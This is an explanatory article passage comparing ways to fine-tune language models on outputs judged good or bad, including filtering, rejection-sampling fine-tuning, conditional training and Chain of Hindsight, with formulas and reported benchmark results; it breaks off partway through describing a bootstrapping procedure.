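# Training on labeled good and bad outputs versus training on good outputs only

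## What can be done with outputs that have been judged good or bad?

Training on good outputs only and training on labeled good and bad outputs are two ways to improve a machine-learning model using outputs that it or another model has produced. Both start with a set of outputs, each with an evaluation, such as a pass or fail, a score, a preference over another output or a written critique. In the first method, called filtering, the developer discards the outputs whose evaluation falls below a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest. In the second, called conditional training, the developer trains the model on all the outputs, places each output's evaluation in the text before it, and asks for outputs with a good evaluation when the model is in use. Researchers have tried both methods on language models and on robots, and they disagree about whether the bad outputs are worth keeping.

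### How a language model learns from examples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

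$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_j p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens already written. So the model holds a distribution over outputs, and a single question can draw many different answers from it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but Melbourne, Sydney and Perth each keep a little. With enough samples, a wrong city will turn up.

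Training shifts this distribution. The developer supplies example outputs, and an optimizer adjusts $\theta$ to raise their log-probability, the logarithm of the quantity above. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then does it on a smaller set of chosen outputs. The number that the optimizer reduces is called the loss. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69, so most of the correction goes to the tokens that the model predicted badly.

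The fine-tuning loss can cover only some of the tokens in a training record. *WeVisCut* (2026), a video-editing system built on a language model, follows the common practice of computing the loss only on the model's own responses, skipping the instructions and the messages that software tools return. The model reads the skipped text as context and learns to write the rest. Conditional training uses this division, because a developer can put the evaluation in the context.

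### Where the evaluations come from

SFT raises the probability of whatever examples it receives, so something else has to judge them first. People can do this, but it takes time and money. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a common substitute, the reward model, which is a second model that developers train on human preferences to score new outputs. Lambert warns that its score is at best a proxy for what people want. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can often do better by comparing a result with the known answer or by running the code.

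In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored text with existing tools, including a classifier that estimates how toxic a sentence is, a detector of personal information, and a style checker for Python code. They then labeled the text good or bad by comparing its score to a threshold.

Judgments can also be written in words. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-nano, a small language model, score each answer and write two comments on it, one in the style of an ordinary user and one in the style of a professional reviewer. They argue that the score alone loses a lot of information, because a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders training methods by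 how much of a critique they preserve, from all of it to a single number. Filtering needs even less information, only a decision to keep or discard each output.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the prompt is "Pens come in packs of 3, and a pack costs 2 euros. How much do 12 pens cost?" A developer samples four answers from a model, and a checker compares each final number with the correct one, 8 euros. The model or behavior that produced the evaluated outputs is called the reference policy.

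- Answer A: "12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 8 euros."
- Answer B: "One pen costs two thirds of a euro. 12 × 2/3 = 8 euros."
- Answer C: "12 × 2 = 24 euros."
- Answer D: "12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 3 = 12 euros."

A and B pass, and C and D fail. With filtering, the developer writes two training records, each with the question as context and a correct answer as the text to learn. When the trained model is used, it receives the plain question. Sampling several outputs per prompt, keeping those that pass a check and fine-tuning on them is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). The method is still used. *WeVisCut* adds a round of RFT after ordinary SFT, with a check at run time, because a model that has only copied recorded steps can meet new failures when it works on its own.

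Conditional training turns the same four answers into four records. In its simplest form, it uses two control tokens, special symbols that mark an answer as good or bad. The good token goes in front of the question in the records for A and B, and the bad token goes there in the records for C and D. The model learns to produce each answer from the token and question that precede it. When the model is in use, the developer puts the good token, called the positive condition, in front of every new question. Without it, the model has no indication of whether to give a good or a bad answer.

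The table sets these records beside a third option, the negative gradient, an update that lowers the probability of a bad output.

| | Filtering | Conditional training | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (good) | raise A after the question | raise A after "good" and the question | raise A after the question |
| Answer B (good) | raise B after the question | raise B after "good" and the question | raise B after the question |
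| Answer C (bad) | no record | raise C after "bad" and the question | lower C after the question |
| Answer D (bad) | no record | raise D after "bad" and the question | lower D after the question |
| Given at use | the question | "good" and the question | the question |

A negative gradient pushes C and D down in the very context where users will ask the question. Conditional training raises the probability of a bad output in the context of a bad label, and never pushes any output down directly. (Probabilities add up to one, so raising some answers in a given context lowers others there, but only as a side effect.)

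Negative gradients come in several forms. The unlikelihood objective that Korbak and colleagues tested adds a term $\log(1-p)$ for each token of a bad passage, where $p$ is the token's probability. This term rises as $p$ shrinks and levels off at zero. *RIFT* (2026) starts from the cruder idea of multiplying each output's log-probability by its reward, so that a negative reward reverses the direction of training. It treats stability as the main difficulty, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, and the loss can therefore keep improving however improbable the bad output has already become. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is similar in one respect, since, as Lambert points out, it also shows a model which responses to avoid.

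Keeping C and D without labels would be a different experiment from all three. Ordinary SFT on the four answers makes the wrong ones more likely after the plain question, and a poor result from it would not show what labels would have achieved.

The evaluation in a conditional record can also be a written comment, a variant called feedback conditioning. The record for D might then open with "right number of packs, but the last step multiplies by pens instead of price", which identifies the mistake, as "bad" alone would not. Luo and colleagues place such feedback between two marker symbols before the question. When the trained model is used, they draw a positive comment from a pool, such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." Developers can also label smaller units than a whole output. Korbak and colleagues put a control token before every sentence or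 line of code and found that this worked substantially better than one label per document.

### Where the two methods came from

Both approaches have been used to control robots and simulated bodies, where a policy, a rule for choosing actions, learns from recorded trajectories of earlier attempts. One approach imitates only selected trajectories. In the textbook version, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, trajectories are ranked by return, the total reward collected along each, and the policy imitates the top few percent. The other approach conditions on the result. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observed in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that a mediocre trajectory is good supervision for reaching a mediocre return, so a policy that takes the return as an input can train on every trajectory. Schmidhuber proposed closely related algorithms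 at the same time, as did Srivastava and colleagues. For text, Keskar and colleagues trained a model on documents that began with control codes for domain or style. These included star ratings for product reviews, an early label of quality, although the stars rated the product and not the writing. Later methods used judgments of the text itself, including Chain of Hindsight, a 2023 method that trains on outputs together with written feedback.

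### What the two sides disagree about

Filtering is simple because it leaves the loss, the prompt format and the way people use the model unchanged. The model also never trains on an output that failed the check. Luo and colleagues, who argue for conditioning, acknowledge that a model trained on every answer with its feedback inevitably absorbs noise, and that filtering for correctness avoids some of it. The drawback is that filtering discards data. In the pen example, it removes half of the sampled answers, including D, whose first step is correct.

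Defenders of conditional training want to keep the outputs that filtering discards, especially where good outputs are rare. Luo and colleagues also argue that a model could combine the strengths of different flawed outputs. If it learns from one answer labeled "correct but long-winded" and another labeled "concise but wrong", it might respond to a request for a correct and concise answer with something the reference policy hardly ever wrote. They compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean because it has learned from captions about each part. They hope the model will generalize this way, but the training loss does not guarantee it. In pretraining, the concern is that filtering reduces the breadth of what the model learns. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing all undesirable text severely handicaps a model's capabilities and can make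 it less robust.

A more ambitious claim is that bad examples teach a model the difference between good and bad. Answers A and D open with the same sentence and first differ at the multiplication. A model trained on A after the good token and D after the bad one has to predict two different second steps from the same first step, so it has to learn what distinguishes them. Training on A and B alone never requires this. Sceptics reply that A already contains the right second step, and that a model can get better at producing D after the bad token without getting any better at producing A after the good one. Much of the disagreement is about this empirical question. The good and bad contexts share the same parameters, so practice in one can help the other, harm it or have no effect on it.

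The main objection to conditional training is that it makes the model competent at bad outputs. Luo and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a model of 7 billion parameters, on one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, each with its written feedback. They then tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 68.5 percent when given thoroughly positive feedback but only 17.1 percent when given thoroughly negative feedback, far below the 63.8 percent it solved before fine-tuning. A standard instruction-tuned version of the same model solved between 76.2 and 77.5 percent regardless of which of the same comments was in its prompt, so the wording alone does not explain the drop.

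Luo and colleagues see the result as encouraging because the model was trained on incorrect answers without losing accuracy under the positive condition, and they consider requests for poor answers rarely useful. That seems fair for incorrect math answers, but toxic or dangerous outputs are more worrying because anyone who can write the condition can request them. The gain over the original model also does not show that the incorrect answers helped. In the same set of experiments, RFT on correct answers alone reached 69.2 percent on MATH500, so the incorrect answers had no visible benefit or harm on this test under the positive condition.

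## How does training on successful samples work, and what does it lose?

The RFT that matched conditional training on MATH500 is a short loop around ordinary SFT. A developer needs a set of prompts, a model that solves at least some of them, and a check. One round has these steps:

1. Sample $k$ outputs for every prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the check on each output.
3. Keep the outputs that pass, usually after removing near-duplicates.
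4. Fine-tune on the kept outputs, with the plain prompt as context.
5. Stop, or return to the first step with the new model.

Filtered behavior cloning, which imitates the top-ranked trajectories in a control task, works the same way. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran one round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 new solutions per problem. They discarded every solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human-written and remaining sampled solutions together. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the test problems rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent,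 with no new human work.

### Imitation that is also reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning step maximizes the sum of log-probabilities over the set of accepted outputs, $\mathcal{D}^+$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^+} \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is plain imitation, but it has a second reading. Let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 if an output passes and 0 if it fails. The model's pass rate on prompt $x$ is then $J_x(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

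$$\nabla J_x(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This expression is a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the expected reward fastest. A developer can estimate it by sampling outputs from the model and averaging the bracket. Failed outputs contribute zero, so the average is the gradient of $L$, up to a constant. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this argument in *STaR* to connect filtering with reinforcement learning.

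The match is exact only while the samples come from the model in training. RFT takes many steps on one batch, so after the first step the samples come from an older version of the model, and training pulls the model toward that version's successful outputs. Suppose the model that answered the pen question writes A 30 percent of the time, B 10 percent, C 40 percent and D 20 percent. Dropping the incorrect answers, C and D, and rescaling leaves A at 75 percent and B at 25. A is still three times as common as B because a pass-or-fail filter can't favor one correct answer over another.

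### What the variants change

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model generates only one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step. When that answer is wrong, the developer shows the model the correct one as a hint and asks for a solution that leads to it. If the model now reaches the right answer, the developer adds its solution to the training set without the hint. Each round restarts from the original pretrained model and trains on the newest set of solutions.

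For the many tasks that have no answer key, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) scores the outputs with a reward model, keeps the best of $K$ for each prompt, and continues training the current model on them. Ranking within a prompt removes the need for a threshold, and every prompt supplies exactly one example. But when all $K$ answers to a prompt are poor, one of them still enters the training set.

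Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe repeated filtering as expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. Their version is called ReST-EM. The expectation step builds a target distribution by reweighting the current model's outputs,

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and the maximization step fits the model to that target. Carried out exactly, each pair of steps can only raise a lower bound on the logarithm of the pass rate. In practice the developer approximates $q$ by sampling and discarding failures, which is the RFT loop again. Singh and colleagues fine-tune the base model afresh in every round, as STaR does, to limit drift. They treat RFT as a single round of their method.

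Imitation learning from language feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a form of filtering that first improves the candidates. The model uses a critique of an output to write refined versions, and the developer trains only on the best one. In the pen example, a comment on answer D might lead to the refinement "12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 8 euros." The failed answer helped produce this training example, but neither D nor the comment appears in the fine-tuning data.

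### Why leaving out the failures keeps training stable

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so $L$ is bounded above. Maximizing $L$ moves the model toward the distribution of accepted outputs, where $L$ can't increase any further. Giving failures a reward of $-1$ removes the upper bound, which causes the instability that *RIFT* treats as the main difficulty.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the danger of training on failures depends on where the samples come from. A model that trains on its own fresh samples hardly ever produces an output it has already made very improbable, so training stops pushing that output's probability down. In a stored dataset, the same output comes up on every pass, and training lowers its probability each time. When Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stored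 GSM8K solutions in this way, its test accuracy fell substantially as it diverged from the model that had written the solutions. Training only on the successes avoids this problem.

They also identify drawbacks of training only on successes. Hard problems yield few successes, and the computing time spent on failed samples is wasted. A model trained only on accepted outputs also stays closer to the reference policy, so the developer has to draw new samples sooner. Their own method keeps the failures and uses a negative gradient to make them less likely. It multiplies each failure's gradient by the ratio of the output's current probability to its original probability, capped at 1, so the gradient shrinks as the output becomes rarer. They report higher accuracy and better use of data than with successes alone. This is evidence that failed samples carry usable information, but it doesn't show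 what a model would learn from them if they were labeled as bad instead of trained on with a negative gradient.

Filtering also needs relatively little memory. RAFT (Dong et al.) needs only one model in memory at a time, because sampling, scoring and training are separate stages. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models when RAFT was published, typically needs four.

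### How far successes alone can go

Early results were good. Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and reached 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger than GPT-J scored 73.0 percent after fine-tuning to give the answers directly.

Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning PaLM 2, a family of Google models, on filtered model-written solutions gave better results than fine-tuning on human-written ones. Quantity could be part of the reason, since a model can supply many solutions per problem and the human data had only one. To control for this, they took about 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared training on one human-written solution per problem with training on one model-written solution per problem. The model-written solutions still gave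 better results. The researchers hypothesize that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

A tougher comparison is with reinforcement learning that also uses the failures. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, set RAFT against several such algorithms, including GRPO, which became popular after the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used it to train their reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the weight

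$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary.

Answers that score above their group's average become more likely and the others become less likely, so a failed answer in a mixed group acts as a negative gradient. In each round, Xiong and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 1,024 math problems, and they tuned every algorithm separately. Their reward was pass or fail, so RAFT trained only on the correct answers. They also tested RAFT++, which still trains only on correct answers but corrects for samples that came from an earlier version of the model. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and stops raising the token's probability once that ratio is too large.

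| Average accuracy on three mathematics tests (percent) | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce (plain policy gradient, rewards +1 and −1) | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller. On the smaller model, plain Reinforce did worse than both positives-only methods, even though it trained on more data. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the correctness of the final answer is too coarse a signal for training against a whole solution. In the pen example, making answer D less likely also makes its correct first step less likely.

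They then removed parts of the training data to see what made GRPO better than Reinforce. The largest gain came from dropping prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong. GRPO does this automatically, since each reward in such a group equals the mean and every weight is zero. So although GRPO learns from failures, part of its advantage comes from ignoring the prompts where every answer failed. The table compares filtering with negative gradients but doesn't cover conditional training, because none of these algorithms puts a label in the context.

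### Easy prompts supply most of the examples

With ten samples per prompt, a prompt the model solves 90 percent of the time contributes about nine training examples, and one it solves 10 percent of the time contributes about one. Training therefore concentrates on the prompts where the model needs the least practice. Many of those nine examples also teach the model little, since it already predicts them well.

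The policy gradient has this imbalance built in. Adding up $\nabla J_x$ over prompts maximizes the average pass rate, and the total weight of the accepted samples from a prompt is its pass rate. If the developer instead takes the same number of successes from every prompt, the expected direction at the start of training becomes

$$\frac{\nabla J_x}{J_x} = \nabla \log J_x,$$

the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate. On that scale, moving a prompt from 1 to 2 percent counts for as much as moving another from 50 to 100.

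In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used collection of model-written solutions. They looked at the part built by sampling answers to the MATH training problems and discarding the wrong ones. People graded these problems on five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level has the most. Yet in the filtered data, 51.1 percent of the hardest problems had no new solution, and that level supplied only 10.5 percent of the examples.

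Their remedy is to keep sampling until each problem has enough correct solutions. One version, Uniform, collects 40 for every problem. The other, Prop2Diff, collects a number proportional to the share of failed attempts, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Both stop at a maximum number of attempts, because a few problems never yield enough. Tong and colleagues compared these datasets with an ordinary filtered dataset of the same size, about 590,000 examples. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote all the solutions. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 35.2 percent over six tests after ordinary filtering, 38.7 with Uniform and 39.7 with Prop2Diff. On MATH, it scored 39.7 after ordinary filtering and 46.6 with Prop2Diff. On GSM8K, where most problems are easy, its score was 0.6 points lower with Prop2Diff than after ordinary filtering.

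The benefit shrank to about one point for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and for a model with heavy mathematical pretraining. Tong and colleagues suspect that such models have already learned most of what they can from these problems, so new problems would help more than new solutions. The remedy also takes a lot of computing. Drawing the roughly 150 million samples took about 160 days on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, although others can reuse the dataset.

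Capping the number of solutions kept per problem takes less compute. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem and kept at most ten. With this cap, a problem with a 90 percent pass rate yields ten examples instead of about 29, and one with a 10 percent pass rate yields about three, so the ratio falls from 9:1 to roughly 3:1.

Conditional training has the same imbalance. It keeps all ten answers to each prompt, but among the records that begin with the good token, those from the easy prompt still outnumber those from the hard prompt nine to one. Most of the hard prompt's records begin with the bad token.

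### Prompts that no sample solves

A prompt drops out of training when all its samples fail. With ten samples, this happens about 35 percent of the time at a 10 percent pass rate and about 90 percent of the time at a 1 percent pass rate. Zelikman and colleagues observed that the STaR training loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. Without hints, its final training set covered 69.7 percent of the CommonsenseQA training problems and only 25.0 percent of the math word problems in GSM8K's training set.

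Hints helped where the model could use them. On CommonsenseQA, they raised coverage to 86.7 percent and accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, coverage reached only 28.7 percent and accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, because the model could seldom construct a valid solution even when it was given the answer. The effect was clearest in addition. Without hints, the model had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next, but with hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after a single round.

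More sampling can also bring such prompts back. Tong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 90 percent of a set of MATH test problems at least once within a little over 100 attempts per problem, and more than 99 percent with enough attempts. But one correct solution per problem may not be enough. When they guaranteed every hard problem a single correct solution and otherwise filtered as usual, accuracy on MATH hardly improved.

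Conditional training would keep the failed attempts on an unsolved prompt. But all of them would carry the bad token, so the model would have no example for that prompt of what should follow the good token. It could benefit only indirectly, from what it learns about the problem by predicting wrong answers. Other methods try to get a more direct benefit from failed attempts, by accepting or rejecting individual steps or by learning from incorrect solutions.

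### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final number would accept "12 − 2 × 2 = 8 euros" as an answer to the pen question, and the model would then be trained on that calculation. The risk is greatest when guesses are often right. CommonsenseQA questions have five choices, so a random guess passes a fifth of the time. If a model knew half the answers and guessed the rest, it would pass on 60 percent of questions, and one in six of its accepted solutions would be lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues show real examples in which the model merely asserts that its chosen answer has the property the question asks for.

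They also tried replacing hints with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the outputs more random. This brought in more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On addition problems, the written working degenerated into nonsense and progress stalled. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in preliminary experiments, hints also substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Hints therefore add training examples for prompts the model couldn't otherwise solve, but they make checking the final answer a less reliable way to keep bad reasoning out of the training set.

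Some evidence suggests that answer checking improves reasoning on balance. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and asked 20 people to rank the explanations. The raters were 30 percent more likely to prefer the explanation from the trained model. The test was small and preliminary, and people can find a bad argument convincing, so it is weak evidence about how often flawed solutions pass the answer check. Yuan and colleagues' extra check on the calculations would catch an arithmetic slip, but it would pass the pen calculation above, whose arithmetic is correct. Conditional training with the same checker has the same weakness, since it would put the good token in front of a lucky guess.

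### Narrowing over repeated rounds

More correct examples helped, provided that they differed from those the model already wrote. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 samples per GSM8K training problem from the LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, and on average 88.7 were correct. These contained only 2.78 distinct solutions, against about 5 for the smaller models, and RFT left the 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy almost unchanged (54.6 percent before, 54.5 after). Pooling the accepted solutions of several models raised the number of distinct solutions to about 13 per problem. Training on this pool brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 49.3 percent, compared with 41.7 percent when it trained on its own samples.

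Repetition can make this worse, because each round draws its samples from a model that has just learned to favor its earlier successes. Xiong and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over different tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, slowed sharply after about 100 rounds, and then fell behind. The researchers argue that a model with low entropy rarely tries a new line of reasoning, and that the failures in GRPO's training data keep its predictions more varied. When they loosened the limit on how far an update may raise a token's probability, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later rounds, still without any failed samples, which gives their explanation some support. *EpiCaR*, a 2026 paper on training models to recognize what they do not know, describes a related problem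 in which STaR improves accuracy but often greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Singh and colleagues found no such narrowing in ReST-EM. They measured the chance that at least one of $K$ samples is correct, which should suffer at large $K$ if a model's outputs have become less varied. The fine-tuned model beat the base model at every $K$ they tried. When they used the most common answer among 64 samples, the fine-tuned model scored 48.82 percent on MATH, against 44.02 percent for the base model. Xiong and colleagues' result probably differed because of the training procedure. ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time, and kept up to ten solutions per problem, while RAFT++ kept updating one model for hundreds of rounds.

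Even a second round of training can hurt when there are few prompts. On APPS, a programming benchmark with 2,342 training problems, ReST-EM's test accuracy fell in the second round even as accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training problems and does worse on new ones. More rounds helped on MATH, which has 7,500 training problems. ReST-EM reached 41 percent in the second round and 41.9 percent in the third, while a single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3 percent.

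## How does training on written feedback work, and does it beat filtering?

Two versions of feedback conditioning have been compared directly with filtering. Chain of Hindsight (2023) puts a bad and a good answer in the same training example, and human raters preferred its outputs to those of a model trained only on preferred answers. The feedback-conditional policy (2025) attaches one comment to each answer. It did slightly worse than filtering when both were trained on a fixed set of answers, but it matched reinforcement learning once it could sample new ones.

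### Two answers in one record

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) starts from preference data, in which a person has compared two outputs for the same prompt, and puts both outputs into one training record. After the pen question, a record might continue "Bad: 12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 3 = 12 euros. Good: 12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 8 euros." The model learns to write the good answer with the bad one in its context, which doesn't happen in filtering or ordinary conditional training.

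The words around the answers come from a list of templates, such as "a bad summary is" followed by "a better summary is", or "you are an unhelpful assistant" followed by "you are a helpful assistant". Most wordings appear in both orders, so the good answer often comes first. Because nobody writes comments on individual answers, the templates carry no more information about each answer than a good or bad control token would. However, a pretrained model has already learned how "helpful" is used, so it may learn faster from that word than from a new symbol.

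The loss covers the answers and skips the feedback phrases. If $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the record, and $m_i$ is 1 inside an answer and 0 elsewhere, training maximizes

$$\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

Liu and colleagues also write that they average the loss over the last answer in the record, which would be narrower than the formula. The formula always trains the model to write the bad answer after a bad cue, as in ordinary conditional training. Under the narrower rule, when a record opens with the bad answer, that answer serves only as context.

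The two answers in a preference pair often resemble each other, so a model can reduce its loss by copying. In the pen record, it can copy the first sentence of the good answer from the bad one without working out how many packs 12 pens make. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0 to 5 percent of the earlier tokens during training, which is only one token at most, on average, in a 20-token answer. They also add a term to the loss that rewards the model for predicting text from the Pile, a large public pretraining collection, to preserve its general language ability. They use the same term for every baseline.

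In use, the model receives the prompt and a positive cue such as "Good", with no bad answer before it. Records that put the good answer first match this situation. The other records train the model to improve on a worse answer it has just read, and it did learn to do this. When Liu and colleagues asked for a summary and then twice for a better one, the Chain of Hindsight model improved its summaries, while a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not.

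### What the raters preferred

Liu and colleagues started with two open models, OPT and GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the STaR experiments. They trained on a combination of three preference datasets, which covered answers to factual questions, summaries of Reddit posts, and dialogues that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then hired 75 raters, who saw two outputs side by side and picked one or declared a tie. The raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage.

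The first of four baselines was SFT on the preferred output of each pair, which is a simple form of filtering. The second, conditional SFT, trained on single outputs with one label each. The third added an unlikelihood term for the rejected outputs, and the fourth was RLHF with PPO. The table gives averages over the judged qualities.

| Chain of Hindsight (CoH) compared with | Summaries: baseline preferred / tie / CoH preferred (percent) | Dialogue: baseline preferred / tie / CoH preferred (percent) |
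|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred outputs | 28.2 / 27.9 / 44.0 | 19.1 / 41.5 / 39.4 |
| Conditional SFT, one label per output | 29.6 / 28.2 / 42.3 | 22.1 / 41.0 / 36.8 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 21.4 / 17.0 / 61.7 | 13.9 / 30.0 / 56.0 |
| RLHF | 30.8 / 24.0 / 45.3 | 23.4 / 39.8 / 36.9 |

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison. On summaries, its lead over unlikelihood training (40.3 points) was larger than its lead over the base model (37.6 points), so unlikelihood training, which uses a negative gradient to make bad outputs less likely, seems not to have improved the summaries. That result has no bearing on whether labeling bad outputs helps.

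Chain of Hindsight's win over conditional SFT has two possible explanations, because the method both replaces a single label with worded templates and puts two outputs in one context. Liu and colleagues partly separated these with an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient. They trained a version with the paired answers and only a binary label. Raters judged the two versions tied in 74.3 percent of cases, preferred the worded version in 15.1 percent and preferred the binary one in 10.6 percent. (The paper's running text gives the last two figures as 14.1 and 11.6 percent.) The binary version also beat RLHF by 42.4 to 32.1 percent, nearly as clearly as the full method did. So the wording seems to have contributed little, and the pairing is the likelier source of the lead over conditional SFT. The paper doesn't include a direct comparison between the binary version and conditional SFT,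 which would settle the question.

Comparing conditional SFT with plain SFT would be a better test of labeling against filtering, because the two differ only in whether the bad outputs are kept under a label. The raters never compared them directly. Chain of Hindsight beat plain SFT by 15.8 points on summaries and conditional SFT by 12.7, which suggests that labels may help slightly. Conditional SFT was also better than plain SFT at identifying which of two dialogues people had preferred, which Liu and colleagues attribute to learning from negative examples. But recognizing a worse dialogue is a different task from writing a better one, and training on labeled bad dialogues gives a model an obvious advantage in recognizing them.

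Plain SFT may also have been a weak baseline, because the preferred summary in a pair can still be poor if the other was worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported that further fine-tuning on preferred summaries did not significantly improve a GPT-J model that had already gone through SFT. A stricter filter, such as RAFT's, which keeps the best of $K$ samples, would have been a stronger baseline.

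Training on the bad outputs did not visibly hurt performance on other tasks. On 22 standard language tests with no examples in the prompt, the Chain of Hindsight model averaged 40.95 percent, against 40.54 for SFT and 40.60 for the original GPT-J. However, at the smaller model sizes that Liu and colleagues tried, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than the SFT baselines, and it overtook them only as the models grew. Training also takes more compute because the records are longer.

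No one appears to have independently replicated these win rates. Luo and colleagues, who proposed the feedback-conditional policy, did not use Chain of Hindsight as a baseline. GPT-J dates from 2021, so the results are good evidence that the idea could work on models of that time, but weaker evidence of how much it helps today.

### One comment on each answer

The feedback-conditional policy drops the pairing. Each record holds one comment, the prompt and one output, and the comment describes that output. What the model should learn from such records follows from Bayes' rule. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the reference policy, and let $e(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the critic writes comment $c$ after reading output $y$. Among all the outputs that receive comment $c$, output $y$ then has the share

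$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e(c \mid x, y')}.$$

This is the posterior distribution, which reweights each output of the reference policy by how likely that output is to earn the comment. In the pen example, the model wrote answer A 30 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent. Suppose the critic writes "correct and easy to follow" about A in 60 percent of cases, about B in 20 percent, and never about C or D. The products are 0.18 and 0.02, so the posterior gives A 90 percent and B 10 percent, compared with 75 and 25 percent under the pass-or-fail filter.

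A developer can't sample from this distribution directly, since the comment exists only once the whole output does and so can't guide the choice of each token. Luo and colleagues instead train a model to imitate it. They collect outputs from the reference policy, have the critic comment on each, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim e}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big],$$

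which is ordinary SFT with the comment in the context. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best solution is the posterior itself, for every comment that can occur in the data. The training never needs to sort the comments into good and bad. Only the person who later asks for an answer has to pick a positive one.

This offline stage uses a fixed set of answers. An online stage follows, which Luo and colleagues call bootstrapping. Each round has these steps:

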